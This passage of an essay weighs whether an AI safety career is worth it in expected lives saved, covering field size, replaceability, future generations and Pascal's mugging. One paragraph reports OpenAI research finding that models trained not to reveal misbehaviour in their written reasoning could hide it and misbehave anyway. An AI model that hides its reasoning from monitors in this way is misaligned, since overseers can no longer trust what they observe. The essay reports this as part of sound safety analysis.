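The number of lives saved is an average over very unequal outcomes. In the first row, the person has about a one in 69,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and otherwise saves nobody. Some philosophers doubt that chances this small should guide a decision. The column is also calculated as if every existential catastrophe killed everyone. If half of them would leave people alive but permanently powerless, the 120,000 falls to 60,000. Counting future generations would raise the number by far more than that.

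A person's p(doom) affects the result only through $d$. If $p$ is the probability of catastrophe and $s$ is the share of it that doubling the field would remove, then $d = p \times s$. For example, a 10% risk and a share of one tenth give the one-point reduction in the first row. With the same share and a field of 1,000, Nanda's 1% gives 12,000 expected lives, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 4,500. But if doubling the field would remove only a thousandth of the risk, Nanda's 1% gives 120.

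Using the tournament experts' probability instead of the superforecasters' multiplies the result by eight, while using an optimistic guess about research instead of a pessimistic one can multiply it by a hundred. Surveys and tournaments have collected thousands of estimates of $p$, but estimates of $s$, which matters just as much to someone choosing a career, are much harder to find.

### Jurkovic's microdooms

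Nikola Jurkovic has published three simple models of how many microdooms a career in AI safety averts. He set the size of the field at 350 people and assumed that the risk was above 20%.

His first model also has logarithmic returns. He assumes that an ideal field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no field, and calculates that one more career averts 49 microdooms. This is more than three times the 14 above, and nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the field. He uses 350 people, and with 1,000 his model gives about 17. The effect of research is similar in both calculations, because his assumptions imply that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by about 1.2 points, close to the one point above.

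In his second model, the existing field lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and a tenth of the people do 90% of the good. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, and the median person only 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is less than the average. Unlike the first model, this one divides the credit for the whole field's work among the people in it. It doesn't estimate the effect of adding one person, since the others might have done much of that person's work anyway.

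The third model has no diminishing returns. Growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so each newcomer averts about ten microdooms.

Jurkovic concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, which equals about 8,000 present lives. He values these at $40 million by assuming that a life is worth the roughly $5,000 that the best global health charities need to save one. His models agree on the minimum of one microdoom, but their agreement is weak evidence because each assumes that the field can lower the risk by ten or twenty percentage points. If the field's growth to 10,000 people lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, the third model would give 0.1 microdooms.

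People who evaluate charities have learned to distrust estimates like these. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that anyone with a very rough calculation should combine it with what they would have expected beforehand. In his experience, the longer his team examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found in it. Suppose you would have guessed that a career averts 0.1 microdooms, the formula gives 14, and you think each number could easily be ten times too high or too low. Your combined estimate should then be halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 1.2. That is a twelfth of the calculated figure, but it still amounts to about 10,000 lives saved in expectation.

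### How many people are in the field?

The number of people working on the problem is easier to estimate than the effect of their work. 80,000 Hours says there were about 300 in 2022 and cites a 2025 analysis that put the total at 1,100. It thinks "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, though not all of them work on power-seeking systems. If the field has 3,000 people and $d$ is still one percentage point, one more person averts about five microdooms, which is equivalent to saving 40,000 lives in expectation.

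The 1,100 consists of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst counted about 300 and 100 in 2022, so the non-technical side has grown much faster. He counted only people at organisations he identified as working on AI safety, which leaves out academics who do safety work elsewhere and a number of Chinese groups. Some of his counts are also too low and others too high. He listed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there counts about 18 in technical work. He listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thinks perhaps a quarter of the centre's work is relevant.

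Even several thousand people would be a small field. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. But the field is growing, and under the formula, each newcomer is less valuable as it grows. The number of technical researchers rose by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. At that rate, the number doubles every 3.6 years, and the effect of adding one more person halves over the same period.

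Growth may now be much faster. Research fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. MATS, one large programme, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though the share may be lower for less prestigious programmes. If most of this year's fellows stay in the field, and later cohorts are as large, somebody who starts a degree now could graduate into a field of 10,000.

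### Would somebody else do the work?

The formula assumes that the field grows by one person. Taking an existing job may not make the field grow, because someone else might have taken the job if you hadn't.

Many of the technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the next candidate is probably almost as good. Suppose the average job averts 14 microdooms and the runner-up would have done it 90% as well. The person who gets the job then adds only 1.4 microdooms directly. Their full effect also depends on what the runner-up does next. The field still grows by one person if the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, but not if they return to work outside safety. Selection is also unreliable, and programmes that receive thousands of applications have little time to read each one, so the runner-up may even be the better researcher.

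Other jobs stay vacant because organisations have trouble finding people who can manage researchers, run operations as a group grows, or combine technical knowledge with experience of government. Some fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Someone who fills one of these hard vacancies displaces nobody and may make others more useful. A good head of operations, for instance, could let an organisation hire several more researchers. The published evidence on hiring suggests that an experienced manager who retrains as a junior researcher may be moving to a job where they contribute less, though most of that evidence comes from a handful of organisations.

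How good a person would be at the work also matters. In Jurkovic's second model, the median person has about a ninth of the average impact. If the effect of adding a person were distributed the same way, a typical newcomer would avert about 1.6 microdooms instead of 14. Jurkovic assumed this distribution rather than measured it, but researchers' impact is unequal to some degree in most fields, and newcomers can't easily predict whether they will be among the few who do most of the good.

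80,000 Hours lists several reasons not to work on AI risk, including being far better suited to another problem, not being free to change careers, and not finding the arguments convincing. It also says people early in their careers usually need one to three years to build skills. If dangerous systems are five years away, someone who trains for three years has only two left for the work itself. Someone whose credence in extinction within ten years is high because they expect dangerous systems soon may therefore have very little time to affect the outcome.

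### Work that raises the risk

Joining the field can also do harm. 80,000 Hours calls the impact of jobs at the leading AI companies "extremely varied and sometimes negative", and says people should probably avoid some roles. A guide to AI risk jobs on the blog Cold Takes warns that your work "will almost certainly be useless (or harmful) according to someone".

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, a danger already familiar from interpretability. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. 80,000 Hours lists it as a way to give AI systems safe goals, and notes that developers use it on most of their leading models. A model that does what people ask is safer in most situations, but it is also a better product, which brings in money for building stronger models.

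Safety research can also provide false reassurance. OpenAI researchers found that models trained not to think about misbehaving in their written reasoning could hide those thoughts and misbehave anyway. A developer who used this training without knowing about the problem would see fewer signs of misbehavior in the reasoning and feel more confident in the model, despite having worse evidence about it than before.

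The formula is proportional to $d$, so someone who is unsure whether the work helps can use the average value of $d$. If you give a 60% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by one, the average $d$ is 0.2 points, and one more person in a field of 1,000 averts about three microdooms. At 50–50 the expected benefit is zero. A modest doubt about the direction of the effect can therefore reduce the expected benefit as much as a large doubt about its size.

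But a person can choose a better project than the average one. Someone who thinks that half the field is making things worse has good reason to choose carefully, and may find that the other half needs them more. They will still have to rely on their own judgement or that of people they trust, because researchers disagree about which projects are harmful and there is no record of averted catastrophes to show who is right.

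### Does a higher p(doom) make the work more worthwhile?

A higher risk of extinction is a stronger reason to do research only if $s$, the share of the risk that research would remove, doesn't fall enough to offset the increase. If $s$ were the same for everybody, the formula's result would be nine times as large for a person who thought the risk was 90% as for one who thought it was 10%. But people often give very high estimates *because* they think the problem is nearly impossible to solve, and then they should also expect $s$ to be smaller.

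Some people in AI safety distinguish three kinds of situation. In one, humanity will be fine whatever safety researchers do, and in another, it is doomed whatever they do. Safety research matters only in the third kind, called "tightrope scenarios", where the outcome is still open. The table gives three imaginary people's credences in each. It assumes that when the outcome is open, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and that doubling a field of 1,000 people would lower it to 40%.

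| | Fine regardless | Doomed regardless | Open | p(doom) | $d$ | Microdooms per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly worried | 85% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 14 |
| Very unsure | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 4 points | 58 |
| Nearly hopeless | 4% | 92% | 4% | 94% | 0.4 points | 6 |

The person with a p(doom) of 94% has less reason to join than the person with 10%, and the person in the middle has the most. Other numbers would give a different order, but raising the risk from 10% to 94% doesn't by itself make research more valuable. The work's value could rise if the person at 10% became more worried, or if the person at 94% became more hopeful.

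80,000 Hours replies to pessimists that the stakes could justify having many more people work on the problem even if the chance of success is low. This is hard to dispute as a claim about humanity, since the alternative is to do nothing about the risk. But the good an individual can expect to do falls in proportion to the chance of success, and if that chance is low enough, another career does more good.

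Pessimism about research may instead be a reason to do something else about AI. Elliot Callender, who attended the San Francisco picnic where Marketplace met Khoriaty, spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI and wants a complete stop to the development of advanced AI. Changing the law may still help even if research can't. Someone who holds that view should estimate $d$ separately for research and for campaigning, and might find that the same p(doom) is a reason not to choose a research career.

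### What the person gives up

Khoriaty's choice gives one way to test the fifth premise. He gave up about $130,000 a year by turning down Amazon. If he had taken the job and donated the difference to charities that save a life for about $5,000, he could have saved 26 people a year, or a little over 1,000 in 40 years. Taxes would change these figures somewhat, and few people would donate the whole difference. A research career would have to avert about an eighth of a microdoom to save as many people in expectation.

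On the first set of inputs, research saves an expected 120,000 lives, more than a hundred times as many as the donations. If doubling the field achieves a hundredth as much, the two careers save about the same number. If the field also has ten times as many people, research saves an expected 120 lives, and the donations save almost nine times as many. All three results are compatible with a p(doom) of 10%, and none requires unusual views about AI.

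Some people would choose the donations even when the calculation favours research, because trials have measured how well the programmes of good global health charities work, while the $d$ in the formula is a guess. The comparison may also be unfair to the Amazon job, because Khoriaty could have donated to AI safety instead of global health. 80,000 Hours includes this option, *earning to give*, in its list of ways to help. The fellowship paid a third of his Amazon salary, so the money he gave up would have paid for two more fellows like him. He was right to take the fellowship if good candidates were scarce, but he could have done more for AI safety by staying at Amazon if they were plentiful and money was short.

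## Does the argument depend on the value of the far future?

The estimate that one more safety researcher might save 120,000 lives leaves out everyone who would be born later. Neel Nanda thought the case was strong enough without them. If he is right, people can accept the argument without deciding whether creating new people is good, or guessing how long humanity would otherwise last.

### Ten million billion lives

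*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the deaths of the last 1% would prevent all the human history that might have happened in that time.

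Bostrom puts a number on this loss. Suppose that Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that each lives for about a century. The number of future lives is then

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16}.$$

If $10^{16}$ lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would save $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. A reduction of one microdoom ($10^{-6}$) is a hundred times larger, so it would save ten billion. Counting only people alive now, it would save about 8,300.

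That is his most conservative estimate. If civilisation spread through space and most minds ran on computers, he thinks there could be at least $10^{52}$ lives. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually give a result ten billion times larger still.)

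He concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral goals. He says the rule assumes that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists.

With stakes this large, averting 14 microdooms or even a thousandth of that outweighs any ordinary good, so it hardly matters which of the two a career achieves. Some philosophers see this as a reason to distrust the calculation.

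### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the argument from future lives "overshoots". A government that followed it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley ask how much the United States should spend if it applied only the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for things like road safety.

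That analysis relies on the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people say they would pay to avoid small risks of death, or from how much extra workers earn for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

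Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since fewer than nine billion people will be alive, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, this gives

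$$0.00055 \times 330{,}000{,}000 = 181{,}500 \text{ lives saved in expectation}.$$

At $7 million each, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Governments value future benefits less than immediate ones, and discounting the total at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if later generations count for nothing.

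The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They consider this a cautious claim and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But nobody has measured the effect, and the package would not be worth its cost if the reduction were below about 0.06 points. Only about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that spending would be justified if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 15 in a million.

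A programme can pass this test without being the best way to save lives. If the package lowers the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. If it lowers the chance by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, which is still three times what the best global health charities need to save one. The AI part of the package may be much better value than the rest. Even so, the calculation is a stronger reason for the US government to spend money than for an altruist to choose this problem over malaria.

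The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Avoiding the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would still be worth $38,000 per person.

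These sums are what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. Removing a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. Jones therefore also models how well the spending works. In most of the cases he tries, the results support spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

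According to DT Next, Jones at first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### When the level of risk makes no difference

If we count only present lives, doubling the risk of extinction doubles the value of reducing that risk by a tenth. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad shows that this can stop being true when future generations count too. He accepts a high risk for the sake of argument, although he gave the lowest estimate of all Carlsmith's reviewers.

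His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, $v$. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, $r$, and nothing after an extinction has any value. Humanity gets the value of the $i$th century only if it survives all $i$ centuries, so the expected value of the future is

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

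Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for the future after it, which add up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The gain does not depend on $r$. If $r$ is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is $0.1v$. If $r$ is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again $0.1v$. A higher $r$ means there is more risk to remove this century, but in this model it also makes later centuries more dangerous, so survival is worth less.

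If the work is instead measured by the percentage points of risk it removes, a higher estimate of the risk lowers its value. Removing 0.1 points is worth $0.005v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 0.2%. A microdoom is also an absolute reduction in risk, so it is worth less when the risk in later centuries is higher.

The future might be worth more if later centuries are better or have more people in them. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth $0.5v$. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth $4.5v$. These results are better for the pessimist, but cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth would be worth $50v$ and almost $50{,}000v$ respectively. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, if that were possible, would be worth only about $0.56v$ at a constant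 value per century and a risk of 20%.

### If the danger passes

The result changes if the risk is high now but will fall later. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the means to destroy themselves, and that some of them learn to control it. If the perils last $N$ centuries and the risk afterwards is $r_l$, the gain from cutting this century's risk is

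$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth $0.02v + 19.98v = 20v$, which is 200 times as much as before. The chance of survival still rises by two percentage points, but survival is now worth a thousand centuries instead of five. Higher risk this century also makes the work more valuable again, so if it were 40%, removing a tenth would be worth $40v$.

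The gain depends heavily on how soon the danger passes and how completely. The table gives it in units of $v$, for a 20% risk during the perils:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

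So a high risk by itself doesn't make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. Someone who makes that claim also has to argue that the risk will soon fall a long way, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments weak:

- **Humanity will become wiser.** Sagan and Ord hope for this, but neither explains why wisdom should grow enough to cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Even uniting the world's largest countries, which each hold at least 5% of its people, would give them at most twenty times as strong a reason to protect humanity.
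- **Richer societies will buy more safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which people value extra consumption less as they get richer and have more to lose. But consumption causes the risk in his model, while people who worry about AI blame technology. He also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.
- **Settlers on other planets will survive.** They would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over Earth would find a few Martian colonists an obstacle.

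Thorstad does not answer the argument that a safely built superintelligence might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under one authority that can manage later risks. This argument matters most for AI, and many people who worry about misaligned AI expect something like this outcome. The argument is incomplete, because an AI that obeys people could obey them in a war. A single authority strong enough to prevent every later catastrophe might also be impossible to remove, and a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe too.

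Assuming that the risk stays at 20% per century forever is also a strong assumption, since it implies that humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years. People who can't say how the risk will fall may still think it could. If they assign a 10% chance to the risk dropping to 0.1% per century after this century, and a 90% chance to it never dropping, then removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about $2.1v$. That is 21 times the value in the simplest model, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the risk drops.

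Thorstad's result also doesn't affect the argument from people alive today. He accepts that some efforts may be so cost-effective that their benefits to living people justify them. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points saves 166 million present lives in expectation, however long humanity lasts afterwards.

### Are there really so many future lives?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises Bostrom's calculation more directly. (*Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) Multiplying a small reduction in risk by all $10^{16}$ lives assumes that humanity, once saved, will survive the full billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower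 than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. People today also have little control over what happens a million years from now.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's scenario is about four billion. Reducing the risk by his millionth of a percentage point then saves about 40 lives instead of a hundred million. Even if 20% forever is far too pessimistic, as Bostrom could argue, the same reduction saves only about 10,000 lives at 0.1% a century.

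Removing one danger also leaves the others in place. In a 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used their highest estimates of the risk to calculate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century and assumes that the programme helps only in this century. This raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. The value of AI safety research similarly depends on whether people who survive AI will die from something else.

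Thorstad's last criticism is that Bostrom asks how many people Earth could support, while the number who will live depends on how many children people have. Women now have about 2.3 children each worldwide, down from more than five in 1965, and far fewer in many countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live.

Groups that have large families might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. Still, nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years, and even a modest chance of a recovery could account for most of the expected future population. The projection is a good reason to stop calling $10^{16}$ a conservative estimate,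 but it gives little support for settling on 30 billion.

These assumptions give very different values for one microdoom:

| Who counts, and what happens later | Future lives at stake | Expected lives saved by one microdoom, including present lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | – | 8,300 |
| Bostrom's scenario, with a 20% risk every century | 4 billion | 12,000 |
| Falling birth rates, with no further extinction risk | 30 billion | 38,000 |
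| Bostrom's scenario, with a 0.1% risk every century | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| Bostrom's scenario, with no further extinction risk | 10 million billion | 10 billion |

In the second and third rows, counting future generations multiplies the result by less than five, which is small next to the hundredfold disagreement about how effective safety research is. Future generations dominate the calculation only if the future is long and fairly safe.

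### Is it good to create people?

Every row after the first also depends on the assumption that a future life counts as much as a present one. On the *total view*, which Bostrom's assumptions resemble, adding a person with a good life makes the world better by the value of that life. On a *neutral* view, it makes the world neither better nor worse, so extinction is terrible mainly because it harms people who already exist. Someone with this view can ignore the size of the future and use the first row. Others hold an intermediate view, that creating a good life does some good but less than saving one.

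The public doesn't clearly favour either view. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which people tended to say that creating happy people is good. In another, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to assume that future life would be much better than life today.

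Most of Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives would be those of digital minds, and he counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity". If AI systems killed everyone and then had good lives themselves, someone who cares only about the total value of the future might not think that most of it had been lost, but anyone who cares about the people alive now would consider it a complete disaster.

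The neutral view can also make more risk look acceptable. In slides from November, Jones (2025) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If people's well-being rises with the logarithm of what they consume, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, they should accept 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain more from living longer than from consuming more. But if the growth also brings cures that halve the death rate, even the more cautious people should accept about 25%, because the cures reduce their risk of dying from diseases such as cancer, and it matters little to them whether disease or AI kills them.

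Future generations would lose everything in that gamble, and they could have had the cures anyway if people had taken longer to develop AI safely. Someone who gives those generations full weight would therefore refuse a 25% risk if waiting could lower it. Both kinds of people have reason to want safety research, because it can lower the risk without delaying the cures. They are much more likely to disagree about whether to stop building advanced AI.

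## Is it a mistake to act on a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe?

On the illustrative figures used earlier, one more safety researcher has about a one in 69,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. Anyone who takes the job for that reason will almost certainly not affect whether one happens. Some critics think there must be a mistake in any calculation that favors such a bet. They compare it to a thought experiment in which a philosopher gives his wallet to a mugger who has no gun.

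### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. But a few symbols are enough to write a number with more digits than the universe has atoms, so he can raise the number of victims much faster than his threat loses credibility. If you multiply the number of victims by the probability that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths are high enough that you should pay. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would follow this calculation literally. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay, but he could not say exactly where the calculation goes wrong.

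*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal sensibly refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money, which makes the bigger promise less likely to come true.

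The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is

$$10^{18} \text{ days} \times 10^{-16} = 100 \text{ days}$$

for the price of one. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. His mistake, if he makes one, is to keep the same probability however much the mugger promises, which he had been too careful to do when the promise was only money.

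Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), retold in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that a brewery is developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint of its ale. The stranger also warns him that the future of humanity will now mug him every waking moment, because everything he does has some tiny chance of affecting it.

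Critics argue that AI safety careers rest on the same reasoning and involve a much larger sacrifice than a pint. Someone asks you to give up a good salary, or a job whose benefits you can see, for a tiny chance of doing immense good. You can't check the probability, and if you doubt it, they can point to how many people might live in the future.

How well this charge fits depends on whose lives the argument counts. Donating the difference between an Amazon salary and a fellowship would save about 1,000 lives over a career. If only the 8.3 billion people alive today count, research must offer a better than one in 8.3 million chance of preventing extinction to save more lives than that in expectation, and nobody can lower this threshold by claiming that more lives are at stake. With Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives, one chance in ten trillion is enough. With his $10^{52}$, the required chance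 is $10^{-49}$, which no evidence could distinguish from zero, so a recruiter who relies on that figure is using the mugger's method.

### Two probabilities

A common reply to people who compare AI risk to Pascal's mugging is that 10% is not a small probability. This is correct as far as it goes, since no serious proposal for ignoring small probabilities would ignore 10%. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*, people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability.

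However, 10% is the chance that the catastrophe happens. The critic may be thinking of the chance that one person's work prevents it, which could be one in 100,000. In that case, across 100,000 worlds like ours, a catastrophe would happen in 10,000 without that person's work and in 9,999 with it. The work would save everyone in one world and make no difference to the survival of the other 99,999.

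"10% is not small" is a good answer to someone who thinks society should ignore the risk, though not to someone who accepts that the world should spend heavily on the problem but doubts that they should devote their own career to it.

### Votes and seat belts

People consider it reasonable to act on some very small chances of making a difference. The EA Forum entry says that the case for working on existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but if it does, it affects millions of people, so its expected benefit can be large.

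If your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and voting takes an hour, that hour is far more likely to be decisive than an hour of research. If a research career of about 80,000 hours has a 14-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, each hour has less than a one-in-five-billion chance. The hour spent voting is over 500 times as likely to make the difference, although the research could save everyone alive and the vote only chooses a government.

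The analogy with voting shows that a small chance of a large benefit can be worth an hour of someone's time. It gives weaker support for spending a career on such a chance, partly because a voter knows much more than a researcher about her chance of changing the outcome. Votes decide elections by a fixed rule, and a voter can estimate the chance of a tie from polls and past results. A researcher may also speed up the systems she is trying to make safe, whereas a vote for one candidate can't help the opponent. And the analogy won't persuade anyone who thinks people vote out of duty, without expecting to change the result.

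The comparison with seat belts has a different problem. Suppose a belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving your life on any one trip. You would be right to wear it, since it takes only a couple of seconds. But you will also make perhaps 40,000 trips, which brings the total chance to about 0.4%. The habit is worthwhile because you repeat it, while most people have only one career. A researcher can reach a similar total only by adding her chance to those of other researchers.

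### Treating small chances as zero

The oldest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this to deal with a game of chance whose expected winnings are infinite. Among recent philosophers, Nicholas Smith thinks this is rationally permissible but not required. Bradley Monton thinks we should do it, but that people may choose, within reason, their own threshold for which probabilities to ignore.

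The proposed thresholds that Kosonen describes differ enormously. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, since reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about so small a difference. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats getting fifty tails in a row as something that will not happen.

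The mathematician Émile Borel called a probability of one in a million negligible "at the human scale", according to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of probability theory. His reason, according to TalkOrigins, was that traffic killed about one person per million in Paris.

Whether a career passes depends on the threshold and the estimate. The first two rows of the table use the earlier formula, in which doubling the field removes one percentage point of risk. The third uses the much more cautious figures in Kosonen's thesis, which come from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years is 0.1%, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, a career that costs $100,000 a year for forty years averts about 0.04 microdooms.

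| Chance that one career prevents a catastrophe | Buffon (100 in a million) | Condorcet (6.9 in a million) | Borel (1 in a million) | Monton (0.0000000005 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in a million (field of 1,000) | Ignore | Count | Count | Count |
| 1.4 in a million (field of 10,000) | Ignore | Ignore | Count | Count |
| 0.04 in a million (cautious figures) | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Count |

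Buffon, Condorcet and Borel all based these thresholds on the risk that one person dies, and it isn't obvious that the thresholds should apply to the death of everyone. Borel thought they shouldn't. He meant one in a million for individual risks such as crossing the street, so citing it against AI safety work misapplies it. For risks "at the terrestrial scale", he divided it by the population of the world and called the result, $10^{-15}$, negligible. A chance of 14 in a million is 14 billion times larger than that.

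Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists four objections to all such thresholds. Any choice of threshold is arbitrary. It is odd for the rules of good decisions to change at one particular probability. People who round down will ignore some important outcomes, and they get no useful advice about choosing between two options that both fall below the line. A simple example shows how strange the results can be. If pressing a button costs nothing and has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life, somebody who treats that chance as zero has no reason to press it. (One can patch this case by using the ignored chances to break ties, but Kosonen shows that more complicated cases of the same kind remain.)

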